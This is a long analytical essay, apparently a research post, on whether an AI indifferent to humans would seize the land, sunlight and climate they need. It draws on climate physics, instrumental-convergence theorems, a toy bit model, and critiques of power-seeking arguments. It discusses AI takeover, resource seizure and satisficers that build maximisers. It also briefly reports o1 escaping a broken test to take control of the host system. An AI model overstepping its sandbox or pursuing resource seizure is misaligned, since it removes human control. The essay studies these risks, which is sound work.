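Suppose a lone settler would need r hours a year for some task, such as making oxygen. In a group of n people, the work per person falls to r divided by a sharing factor, n^α. The exponent α is 0 if sharing saves nothing and 1 if the group needs no more work in total than one person would. Salotti put α at 0.7 for oxygen, since a hundred people can share one plant, and at 0.3 for farming, since more people need more food. A settlement can survive if

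r₁/n^α₁ + r₂/n^α₂ + … < hours available per person.

Adding up Salotti's figures for all 31 activities gives these totals, in hours per person per Martian year. The year there has 16,487 hours.

| Type of work | 1 settler | 110 settlers | 1,000 settlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, including mining and metals | 30,100 | 1,800 | 480 |
| Childcare, health, education and social life | 8,800 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
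| Energy | 7,000 | 410 | 110 |
| Farming, air, water and waste | 6,800 | 770 | 310 |
| Building and maintenance | 6,000 | 600 | 220 |
| Total | 58,700 | 6,800 | 3,500 |

A lone settler would need to work more than three times the number of hours in a year. Most of that work would be in industry, because one person needs a mine, a furnace and a workshop almost as much as a hundred people do.

The figure of 110 settlers is a rough estimate. Salotti sets the available time at 31.25 percent of the year, or 5,150 hours, but the published inputs reach that limit at about 250 settlers, not 110. The limit also seems too low. Sleep, meals and washing take 10 hours of each 24, which leaves 14, and subtracting a quarter for children and the old leaves 44 percent of the year. With that limit, the same inputs give about 93 settlers. The inputs are also guesses with wide margins, such as 5,640 hours for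 making metal, give or take 3,800.

The settlers in this model live without computers, robots or artificial lighting, yet still make solar cells and spacesuits, which Salotti acknowledges would be difficult. They also could not make the lamps that a farm like the one in BIOS-3 needs, so the smallest population could not live off the smallest growing area.

Counting hours leaves out knowledge. A settlement with time to spare still fails if its only doctor or metalworker dies without a successor. If survival requires T trades, each trade needs k people who know it, each worker can master m trades, and a fraction w of the population works, then the population must be at least

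T × k / (m × w).

A settlement that needs three people in each of 200 trades can fill those roles with 300 workers if each worker practises two trades. If half the population works, the settlement needs 600 people. The inputs are invented. The calculation does not include the amount of goods the settlement uses, because halving everyone's consumption would not reduce the number of trades.

A smaller settlement therefore needs more industrial work per person, although its needs for food, water and oxygen shrink roughly in proportion to its population. With Salotti's exponent of 0.6, cutting a settlement from 1,000 people to 100 reduces its total industrial work by only 60 percent, so each person has four times as much to do. More complex technology adds to the work that must be done regardless of population. Hein and colleagues cite an estimate that a world ship would have to repair or replace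 several components every second.

Settlers would have less work to do on Earth, which already provides air, pressure and protection from radiation. Land would hardly limit them, since forty thousand people on the vegetarian diet would need 52 square kilometres of fields, or one part in 2.9 million of Earth's land. If someone else supplied tools, medicines and spare parts, the settlers would need little more than those fields and a healthy mix of founders. Otherwise they would also need ores, fuel and enough skilled people to use them.

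## Keeping the climate livable

Feeding everyone by present methods takes about 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, but people who live in the open also depend on the other 99 percent. Sunlight keeps the air and oceans warm and evaporates the water that falls as rain. Evaporating the 110,000 cubic kilometres of water that fall on land each year takes about 8,500 terawatts of sunlight, five times as much as today's food supply requires.

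An AI could therefore end farming without touching any farmland, by dimming the sunlight, heating the surface or changing the air. How much of this change people could survive depends on how strongly the temperature responds to it.

### The fourth-root rule

Earth's temperature holds steady when the planet radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs. An average of 340 watts of sunlight reaches each square metre of Earth. The planet reflects about 30 percent of this and absorbs the other 238 watts, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its whole surface.

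Warm objects radiate in proportion to the fourth power of their temperature T, measured in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so Earth's average of 15 °C is 288 K. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as

absorbed power per square metre = τσT⁴.

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴, and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that effectively escapes through the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases and clouds reduce τ to about 0.61. If all the radiation escaped, the surface would average 255 K, or −18 °C.

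Temperature therefore follows the fourth root of absorbed power, and a small percentage change in power changes the temperature by a quarter of that percentage. For 1 percent less sunlight, the cooling is

288 × (1 − 0.99^¼) = 0.72 K.

Starting from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, gives 0.64 K. So the rule predicts 0.6 to 0.7 K of cooling for each percent of sunlight lost.

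### Waste heat

The same calculation shows how much industry Earth's surface can hold. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. That is one part in 6,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and by the fourth-root rule it warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree.

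Growth in energy use would change this quickly. After about six doublings, energy use would be 60 times what it is now, and the heat it released would equal 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. After about nine doublings, it would be 600 times what it is now, and the heat would equal 10 percent of absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the surface by 6 to 7 K before any feedbacks.

How long this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, and at that rate six doublings take 210 years and nine take 320. In 1975 von Hoerner assumed 7 percent growth and expected waste heat to reach its limit around 2050, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018). An automated industry that doubled every year would reach the limit in nine years.

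Fossil fuels, nuclear reactors and power beamed down from space all add their full energy to the surface as heat. Solar panels on the ground use light that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels with perfect efficiency would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Real panels add more, because they turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity. A black panel with 20 percent efficiency adds 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity on ground that reflects 30 percent of sunlight. On the ocean, which reflects only about 7 percent, it would add about a third of a watt.

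*Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) points out that wind and wave power also use energy already flowing through the climate. Balbi and Lingam doubt that these sources could support exponential growth for long.

These are global averages, and heat can be far more intense close to its source. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, report that human activity releases a few watts per square metre in suburbs and several hundred in dense city centres. If industry released 300 watts per square metre, it would have to cover 4 million square kilometres, nearly 3 percent of the land, to release 1 percent as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

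Moving air spreads the heat from factories. In 1878 Eaton calculated that London's coal fires, at 12 watts per square metre, would warm the city's air by 1.2 K an hour if nothing carried the heat away. The city warmed far less than this because the heat escaped into the air above and around it. Living far from the factories would therefore spare people the worst of the local warming, but not the rise in the global average temperature.

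### Feedbacks

The fourth-root rule leaves out most of the processes that shape a real climate. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, lists several feedbacks that change the result, including water vapour, clouds and surface reflectivity. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Cooling spreads ice and snow, which reflect sunlight and cause further cooling.

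In *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets*, Wolf, Shields and colleagues (2017) included these processes in a three-dimensional climate model. They kept carbon dioxide near its present level and varied the sunlight. The last column of the table shows what the fourth-root rule alone predicts.

| Sunlight compared with today | Climate in the model | Average temperature in the model | Fourth-root rule |
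|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% less | Ice covers the whole ocean | −38 °C or lower | 9 °C |
| 4% less | Ice reaches the tropics | −38 to −23 °C | 12 °C |
| The same | Present climate | 16 °C | 15 °C |
| 6.7% more | Most people face long periods of lethal heat | 27 °C | 20 °C |
| 11.9% more | Abrupt jump to a much hotter, wetter state | from about 42 to 57 °C | 23 °C |

On the warm side, the model gives about 1.6 K per percent of sunlight, more than twice the simple figure. Studies of deliberate dimming suggest a similar number. *Clouds dissipate quickly during solar eclipses as the land surface cools* (2024) reports that in climate models, 3.5 to 5 percent less sunlight largely cancels the warming from four times as much carbon dioxide. Wolf and colleagues cite a range of 2.1 to 4.7 K of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. At the middle of that range, quadrupling it causes about 6.8 K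 of warming, so a 1 percent change in sunlight changes the temperature by 1.4 to 1.9 K.

Measurements of the real planet provide another check. By 2025, human activity was altering Earth's energy balance by 3.10 watts per square metre, according to IGCC's briefing for policymakers, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026). That is nearly 80 times the direct effect of waste heat. Forster, Walsh and colleagues found in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) that from 2013 to 2025 the planet absorbed an average of 1.12 watts per square metre more than it radiated, with most of the surplus going into the oceans. Subtracting this surplus from 3.10 leaves 1.98 watts per square metre, or 0.83 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 K, which is 1.65 K for each percent of absorbed sunlight. The match with the model is partly luck, since the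 inputs are uncertain, but 0.7 K per percent is clearly too low.

Feedbacks also lower the limit on industry. In Wolf and colleagues' model, most people would face lethal heat once the planet absorbed 6.7 percent more energy. Waste heat would add that much at 400 times present energy use, which is between eight and nine doublings. Less than one further doubling would bring the planet to the abrupt jump in the last row. Ecosystems could fail earlier, since Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 K is enough to collapse global biodiversity. At 1.6 K of warming for each percent of extra energy absorbed, waste heat would cause that rise at about 220 times present energy use.

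Other models give different upper limits. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) finds that the oceans would begin to evaporate uncontrollably at an average of 375 watts of sunlight per square metre, 10 percent above today's level. *Climate Sensitivity to Ozone* (Gomez-Leal, Kaltenegger and colleagues, 2019) finds that water vapour would become abundant in the upper atmosphere at 16 percent more sunlight, or 21 percent if the air contained no ozone. People would be in serious danger well before sunlight reached either level.

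The cold limit is even less certain. Wolf and colleagues' cold simulations left out continents and the ocean currents that carry heat towards the poles, so their planet freezes more easily than Earth would. Obase, Kodama and colleagues included today's continents and a moving ocean in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026). Their simulated oceans froze over completely after about 1,330 years with 6 percent less sunlight, and after 430 years with 9 percent less. With 4 percent less, the ice had spread after 2,000 years but had not covered the oceans. In earlier models of the same kind, the oceans froze over completely only after sunlight fell by 8 to 10.5 percent.

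Heat stored in the oceans would delay the final freeze for a long time. Harvests would suffer much sooner, because cooling starts as soon as the light dims.

### Offsetting the heat

An AI that wanted to keep both its factories and the climate could try to cancel the warming, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Based on the figures for dimming, each halving of the concentration offsets roughly 2 percent more absorbed power, so offsetting 10 percent would take about five halvings. That would leave around 13 parts per million, far below the 50 or so at which wheat and rice stop gaining carbon. This method could therefore offset perhaps 6 percent before these crops stopped growing.

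Removing too much carbon dioxide without the extra heat would risk freezing the planet. In *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), a simulated planet with today's sunlight froze over at 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide or less, but only if the continents were bare rock as reflective as granite. Plants make freezing less likely by darkening the land, so an industry that stripped away vegetation while taking carbon dioxide from the air would increase the risk in both ways.

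The other way is to shade the planet. Mirrors or dust could block as much sunlight as the factories added in heat, and crops could tolerate a few percent less light. Rain would still change, because it depends on where energy enters the climate as well as on the average temperature. According to the eclipse paper, models of dimming predict an extra loss of rain in the tropics. *Can we use linear response theory to assess geoengineering strategies?* (2018) also found drying near the equator when reduced sunlight offset the warming from added carbon dioxide. Both results concern greenhouse warming, so they are only a rough guide to a planet heated by factories.

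### Sparing a share and sparing its surroundings

People with enough land and sunlight for their crops are safe only if activity on the rest of the planet keeps their surroundings livable. The rain on a farm comes largely from water that evaporated elsewhere, and winds carry heat and gases across any boundary. A reserve with 7 percent of the land, even the best farmland, would not protect the people in it if industry on the other 93 percent warmed the whole planet by 12 K.

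Having fewer people hardly reduces the sunlight needed to keep the climate livable. A million people need about one eight-thousandth as much farmland as 8.3 billion, but if they live in the open, they need the same warm oceans and nearly the same rainfall. Either population therefore needs nearly all the sunlight Earth now receives.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from the byproducts of rapid industrialisation a more plausible cause of human death than blocked sunlight. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that this damage is "much more important than the dyson sphere", meaning collectors around the Sun that would block Earth's light.

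Christiano gave no calculation for this, but comparing the limits on waste heat and lost sunlight supports him. Waste heat becomes lethal after about nine doublings of present energy use. To dim Earth by 4 percent, collectors spread evenly around the Sun would have to catch 4 percent of its output, which is about 39 doublings away. If industry grew on Earth first, the heat would kill people long before the shade did. The argument is weaker if the AI moves its industry into space early, because machines there can radiate their heat away without warming Earth. Even then, the first factories and launch sites would be on the ground, and their gases and dust could do harm at energy levels far below the heat limit.

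If the climate left those limits, people could survive only in heated, cooled or sealed shelters. They would then need mainly power, machinery and spare parts, and much less land. Moving heat from a room at 22 °C to outside air at 57 °C, for example, takes at least 0.12 joules of work per joule of heat, and real machines need several times more. A person gives off only 100 watts of heat, but growing that person's food under lamps, as in the sealed habitats, releases at least 8,500. Pumping that heat out would take a minimum of about 1,000 watts, in addition to the power for the lamps.

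## Why an indifferent AI would take even a small share

An AI that kept the climate livable would have to limit what it did with the rest of the planet, and possibly with the Sun. The argument that an indifferent AI would accept no such limits is that it would take the land and sunlight people live on if it gained more than it lost by taking them. The resources it could get elsewhere would affect that decision only if it had to choose between them and the ones people live on.

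### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky argues only that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He uses the example of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion in 2024. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted one, but his wealth gives a stranger no reason to expect $77 from him. Yudkowsky does not deny that Arnault gives money away. But if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy.

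The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses more ordinary examples. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, though it would take almost no effort. Most people also never put out the small amount of sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed.

These comparisons involve giving, whereas people already have their sunlight and the AI would have to take it. Someone who refuses to give a stranger 77 dollars usually won't steal 77 dollars from one either, because of conscience, law and reputation. An indifferent AI would have no conscience, and law and reputation would restrain it only if somebody could enforce them. Without such restraints, the AI would give up as much by not taking something as by giving the same thing away.

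In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks whether the living things on Earth contain more energy than the AI would use to get it. If they do, the AI can harvest them as well as the Sun. People tend to ask instead whether the Sun has more energy than the living things, which it obviously does, but the AI doesn't have to choose between them.

### A model with regions and resources

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would all try to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. To test the claim, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

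Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the AI chooses an action for each region. Actions can use up resources, produce them, or require the AI to have them. Resources include energy and matter but also machines and techniques. After a finite number of steps the AI stops, and its utility depends only on the final state of each region:

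U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The AI picks whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest.

Let h be the region where people live. The AI is indifferent to h if U_h is a constant function, so that

U_h(s) = U_h(s′) for every two states s and s′.

An AI indifferent to region h places the same value on a city, a forest or bare rock there. It may still act in h to get resources for use in other regions.

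Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it ties up and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start.

Their Theorem 1 covers an indifferent AI that could have a cheap lunch in h using only resources it does not need elsewhere. Taking the lunch never lowers the AI's utility, so at least one of its best strategies includes taking something from h. Taking is not yet certain, because a strategy that leaves h alone may be equally good.

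Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it becomes certain. Let u be the highest utility the AI can get from all the other regions without resources from h. Let v be what it can get from them with the resources that a cheap lunch in h provides. Then

if v > u, every optimal strategy takes resources from h.

For the proof, let c be the constant value of the human region h. A strategy that takes nothing from h scores at most u + c, and the strategy with the cheap lunch scores v + c. Since c is the same in both scores whatever happens to the people, it cancels.

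Theorem 3 extends this to an AI that does care about the human region, but only a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that anything happening in h can make to the AI's utility, or max |U_h(s) − U_h(s′)|. Then

if v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from h.

For concern about humans to keep the AI out, Δ must therefore be at least as large as the gain, v − u.

"Takes resources" is a weak phrase here, because an AI would satisfy it by putting a single solar panel in an empty desert or by buying something from the inhabitants. Dividing h into many small regions, such as single square metres, and applying the theorem to each gives a stronger conclusion. An indifferent AI would then spare a square metre only if the resources there would add nothing to what it could achieve with everything else, or if extracting them would use too many resources.

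The model also assumes that what happens in one region affects the others only through the AI's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries. This assumption understates the danger to people. In the model, they are safe in any region the AI leaves untouched, but on Earth, waste heat from the regions it uses could kill them.

### A universe of eight bits

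Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The AI can burn any 0 or 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

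Suppose a universe has two regions of four bits each. The human region holds 1, 0, 1, 1, and the AI gives each 1 there a weight of w. The other region holds 0, 0, 0, 0, and the AI would give any 1 there a weight of 1.

Suppose first that w = 0, so the AI is indifferent to the human region. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits for the energy to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns all four human bits, it has enough energy to turn every bit in its own region into a 1, and it scores 4. In Theorem 2's terms, u is 2 and v is 4, so the AI takes the human bits.

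With a positive weight, the AI has four options worth considering:

| Treatment of the human region | 1s left there | 1s in the other region | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn all four bits | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Burn the 0 and one of the 1s | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w |
| Leave it untouched | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3w |
| Turn the 0 into a 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4w |

When w is below 1/2, the AI scores highest by burning everything. Between 1/2 and 1, it keeps two of the three 1s. Above 1, it takes nothing from the human region and uses energy from the other region to rewrite the 0. Leaving the humans exactly as they were is never the single best option, though at w = 1 it ties with two others at 5 points each.

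Theorem 3 gives the lower threshold. The human region can end with zero to four 1s, so Δ is 4w, and the condition v > u + Δ becomes 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 1/2. Above that weight, the theorem no longer guarantees that the AI will take anything, although in this example the AI keeps taking until w reaches 1.

The 0 in the human region might represent something people value, but an AI that put a high weight on the region would still overwrite it, because the AI values 1s and not what the people there want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that even an AI that cares about the region where humans live may not leave them in peace. This conclusion would not hold if U_h measured how well the region suited the people in it, because a high weight would then protect them.

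### What Earth's living things are worth as fuel

The physicist Frank Tipler took the opposing view in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015). He argued that AIs will leave Earth for good because they will have the whole universe to expand into, while humans are adapted to "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to make an AI leave people alone. They accept that computers may be easier to cool in space and that sunlight may be easier to collect there. But an AI with better sites elsewhere still gains from stripping Earth as well, if doing so yields more resources than it uses. Tipler would have to show that it yields less.

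However, abundant resources elsewhere could delay an AI from taking the small share that humans need. An AI with few machines would send them to the richest sites first and have none to spare for that share. Once machines can build more machines, the shortage ends and poorer sites become worth harvesting too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning all that living matter would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Soares gives the same ratio from memory in his post.

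Bar-On and colleagues' estimate that living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon provides a check. Burning carbohydrate releases about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so that much carbon corresponds to 2.2 × 10²² joules, or 1.5 × 10⁸ joules per square metre of land. The Sun emits that total in about 60 microseconds.

The ten-day figure compares raw energy, but with present technology the biomass would be worth more. A power station that turned 30 percent of the biomass's energy into electricity would get about as much from a square metre of it as a typical solar farm gets from a square metre of ground in two months. However, an AI can burn the biomass only once, while the sunlight keeps coming. Over a year, the sunlight on a square metre carries more than 36 times the energy in the living matter.

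Human bodies would provide an AI with little energy. Yudkowsky wrote that people are made of atoms an AI "can use for something else", but a person's body contains about 6 × 10⁸ joules. The 0.13 hectares that grow a vegetarian diet for that person receive about 20 times as much energy in sunlight every day. An AI looking for energy would therefore gain far more by taking the farmland than by using people's bodies as fuel.

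The oceans may be worth more than either to an AI that starts on Earth. The book's website suggests that an AI could use them to cool computers. Heating all the seawater until it boiled away would absorb about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, more than 100,000 times the energy in all living things.

People already get a net gain from burning wood and building solar panels, so much of this would yield a net gain even without better technology. That satisfies the main condition of Theorem 2, provided that nobody can stop the AI or penalize it for what it does.

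### When taking carries a risk

In the model, the AI knows the outcome of every strategy. In reality it might try to take people's share and fail. Suppose it already has resources R, measured in units of the share it could take. An attempt to take one more unit fails with probability p, and failure costs the AI everything. If utility is proportional to resources, the attempt is worthwhile when

(1 − p)(R + 1) > R, or p < 1 / (R + 1).

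The smaller people's share is relative to what an AI already has, the less risk the AI will accept to take it. An AI that already has nearly all of the Sun's output and could add the sunlight that falls on Earth has an R of 2.2 billion, so it would try only if its chance of losing everything was below one in 2.2 billion. An early AI whose resources equal those it hopes to take has an R of 1 and would accept any risk below one half.

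A very powerful AI might face so little risk from humanity, though, that the risk would not protect people. In his reply to Soares's post, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion.

The same estimate weakens another of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill people. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. If watching them takes as few resources as Christiano supposes, the AI gains very little from killing them for safety.

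Competition with other AIs could give an AI more reason to take the share humans need. Christiano points out that a delay of a few days hardly changes what AIs as a group can get, but a single AI that delayed could lose much of its share if the others moved faster. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such a conflict. A rival AI could also help people if it wanted them alive and was strong enough to punish an attack on them.

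While humans are still strong, they might make seizing their resources less worthwhile for an AI. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the AI trades with people only while trade yields more than seizing what they have, so this protection weakens as the AI becomes more powerful.

### Preferences that more resources do not satisfy

The argument so far applies to an AI that can always use more resources. A preference is satiable if, beyond some amount, more resources don't satisfy it any better. An AI with only satiable preferences might have no use for people's share, but this depends on the exact shape of its utility function.

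Some utility functions have an upper limit but never stop rising. One example is

U = R / (R + 1),

which gets ever closer to 1. Let R again be the AI's resources as a multiple of the sunlight that falls on Earth. At 2.2 billion units, one more unit raises the AI's utility by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. That is still more than zero, so v > u and Theorem 2 applies. If taking is free, the AI takes.

The limit makes a great difference once taking resources has a downside. This AI would risk everything for Earth's sunlight only if the chance of failure were below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for an AI whose utility is proportional to resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they prefer, for example, a certain 40 dollars to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Such AIs might accept a modest payment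 rather than attempt a rebellion that could fail. The method would not restrain an AI that could take everything without risk.

Other utility functions become flat. With U = min(R, 10), an AI that already has 10 units gains nothing from an eleventh. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because v equals u. Theorem 1 still applies, and the AI also loses nothing by taking more. Whether people survive then depends on how the AI chooses between options it values equally. It may also have indirect uses for more resources, such as guarding what it has or repeatedly checking that it has 10 units.

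An AI would run out of uses for more resources only if all of its preferences could be fully satisfied, and it would probably have many. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares a person's need for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with a wish to make the world better, which has no obvious end. Someone who has both will always have a use for more resources. Yudkowsky expects training to produce AIs with a jumble of goals, at least one of which could always be served slightly better with a little more energy.

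The more independent goals an AI has, the less likely it is that all of them are satiable. If it had a hundred such goals, each with a 95 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all were satiable would be only 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and goals that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent. Developers who found a way to make one goal satiable might be able to do the same for the rest.

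Yudkowsky doubts that they would want to. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. He argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to persist. In a 2024 security test, for instance, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test setup had kept the program from starting. The model used a second fault to take control of the surrounding system, then restarted the program and made it print the answer.

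This is evidence of persistence within a task, which is different from an unlimited drive to acquire resources. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess program Stockfish, contests every pawn but never tries to acquire more computers to play better chess. An AI that plans in the wider world would have more ways to pursue its goals than a chess program does, so the example shows only that a system can be persistent without seeking unlimited resources.

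### Satisficers that build maximisers

A satisficer is an agent that looks for a good enough outcome, while a maximiser looks for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1956, and it seems to offer a way to build an AI that stops before taking everything. Yudkowsky objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, just as a very lazy person might create hard-working servants.

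Stuart Armstrong set out this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a target. A maximiser with the same utility function always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not. So, writing E for the expected value,

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

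If the satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, a maximiser could carry out that plan or a better one. Becoming a maximiser may therefore be an easy way for the satisficer to reach its target, especially if it can rewrite its own code.

A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9, and her expected prize rises to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

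In the example, Sally has a reason to change only because she cannot expect 9 paperclips as she is. An AI that wanted only a few kilowatts would have countless ways to get them, and building a maximiser would be just one. Its choice would depend on how it picks among acceptable plans, which Armstrong's definition does not specify. If it picked the plan that took the least effort, it might still build a maximiser if doing so required only a small change to the code.

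Much also depends on what the AI wants enough of. Armstrong's satisficer aims for a target average number of paperclips, so it would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. An AI that valued each paperclip equally up to 9, and gave no value to any more, would reject the gamble and make 9. It would gain nothing from an ally that wanted more. If its utility fell to zero above 10 paperclips, it would have a reason not to create an ordinary paperclip maximiser. Another reader noted that trying to take over the world provokes opposition, so a satisficer might do better by asking for very little.

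These designs remove the AI's reason to take people's share, but only if the AI keeps its limits when it changes its own code or builds other AIs. None of them gives the AI a reason to protect people. Some may still be useful. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider granting AIs unintended wishes that take little to satisfy, because refusing them can needlessly turn an AI into an opponent.

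### What the theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly. He calls this result "plausible, but not especially novel" and compares it to how he treats coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. He objects that the model gives no reason to expect such an AI.

In the Bit Universe, for example, the weight on the human region is given. Thorstad argues that designers would naturally make it large, and the AI would then move resources into the region where people live. One of the simple safeguards he suggests is to have the AI estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. With w = 0 in the example above, burning the human bits would score 4γ and sparing them would score 2, so the AI would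 spare them if γ were below one half. For a share as small as Earth's part of the Sun's output, a γ only slightly below 1 would be enough to protect it.

An AI with this safeguard would no longer be indifferent, since its choices would depend on what humans think of them. The safeguard is easy to write into a toy model, but training a real AI to estimate γ honestly, and to keep caring about it as it became more capable, is the alignment problem again. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would probably not object to the safeguard itself, because they conclude that developers should either build AIs that do not maximise or give them goals that include what people value.

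Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point where humanity permanently lost control of its future. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful must show that AIs would lack any such restraint or that some other goal would override it.

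Theorem 3 covers both an AI that values people so little that Δ is tiny and one that values something else so much that v − u is huge, but it gives no probability for either. Thorstad considers both unlikely in the absence of further argument, partly because language models already show a good grasp of human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure, and it refused for the right reasons. Thorstad recognises that understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it. A model's answer to a question is also limited evidence of what it would do with great power.

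In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much can be predicted about an AI without knowing its goals. He notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares make substantial assumptions about the AI's situation, such as separate regions with fixed rules for producing resources. His own model uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices and chance events decide the rest. He draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. A position gives the agent more power if it allows a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

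Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Acquiring all-purpose resources without giving anything up would come close to extending its options in every direction.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what an agent will choose in every such case. The choice can depend on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent satisfied by three of the outcomes prefers the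 first position, because it can rule out the fourth, which would still have a one-in-six chance in the second position. An agent satisfied by only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third.

The prediction that an AI will seek power is strongest when it could gain near-absolute power, enough to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An AI with almost any goal would want such power, unless it was already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what AIs will do in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous.

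Even for a dominant AI, taking people's share might not purely expand its options. It would gain resources but lose the option of a future with these people in it, unless it could bring them back. An indifferent AI would lose nothing it valued. Tarsney's random agents, however, may rank a world with humans above or below the same world without them, and because people's share is so small, even a slight preference could decide what happens to the people.

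## What sparing humans would cost the AI

Sparing people takes the largest share of an AI's resources while it has only Earth, because the farmland, power and cool climate that people need are then much of what it could use. Once it has the whole Solar System, they are a tiny part. An AI that values resources in the far future as much as resources now loses little even in the early stage, because slower growth on Earth only means it reaches the same size somewhat later.

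### While the AI has only Earth

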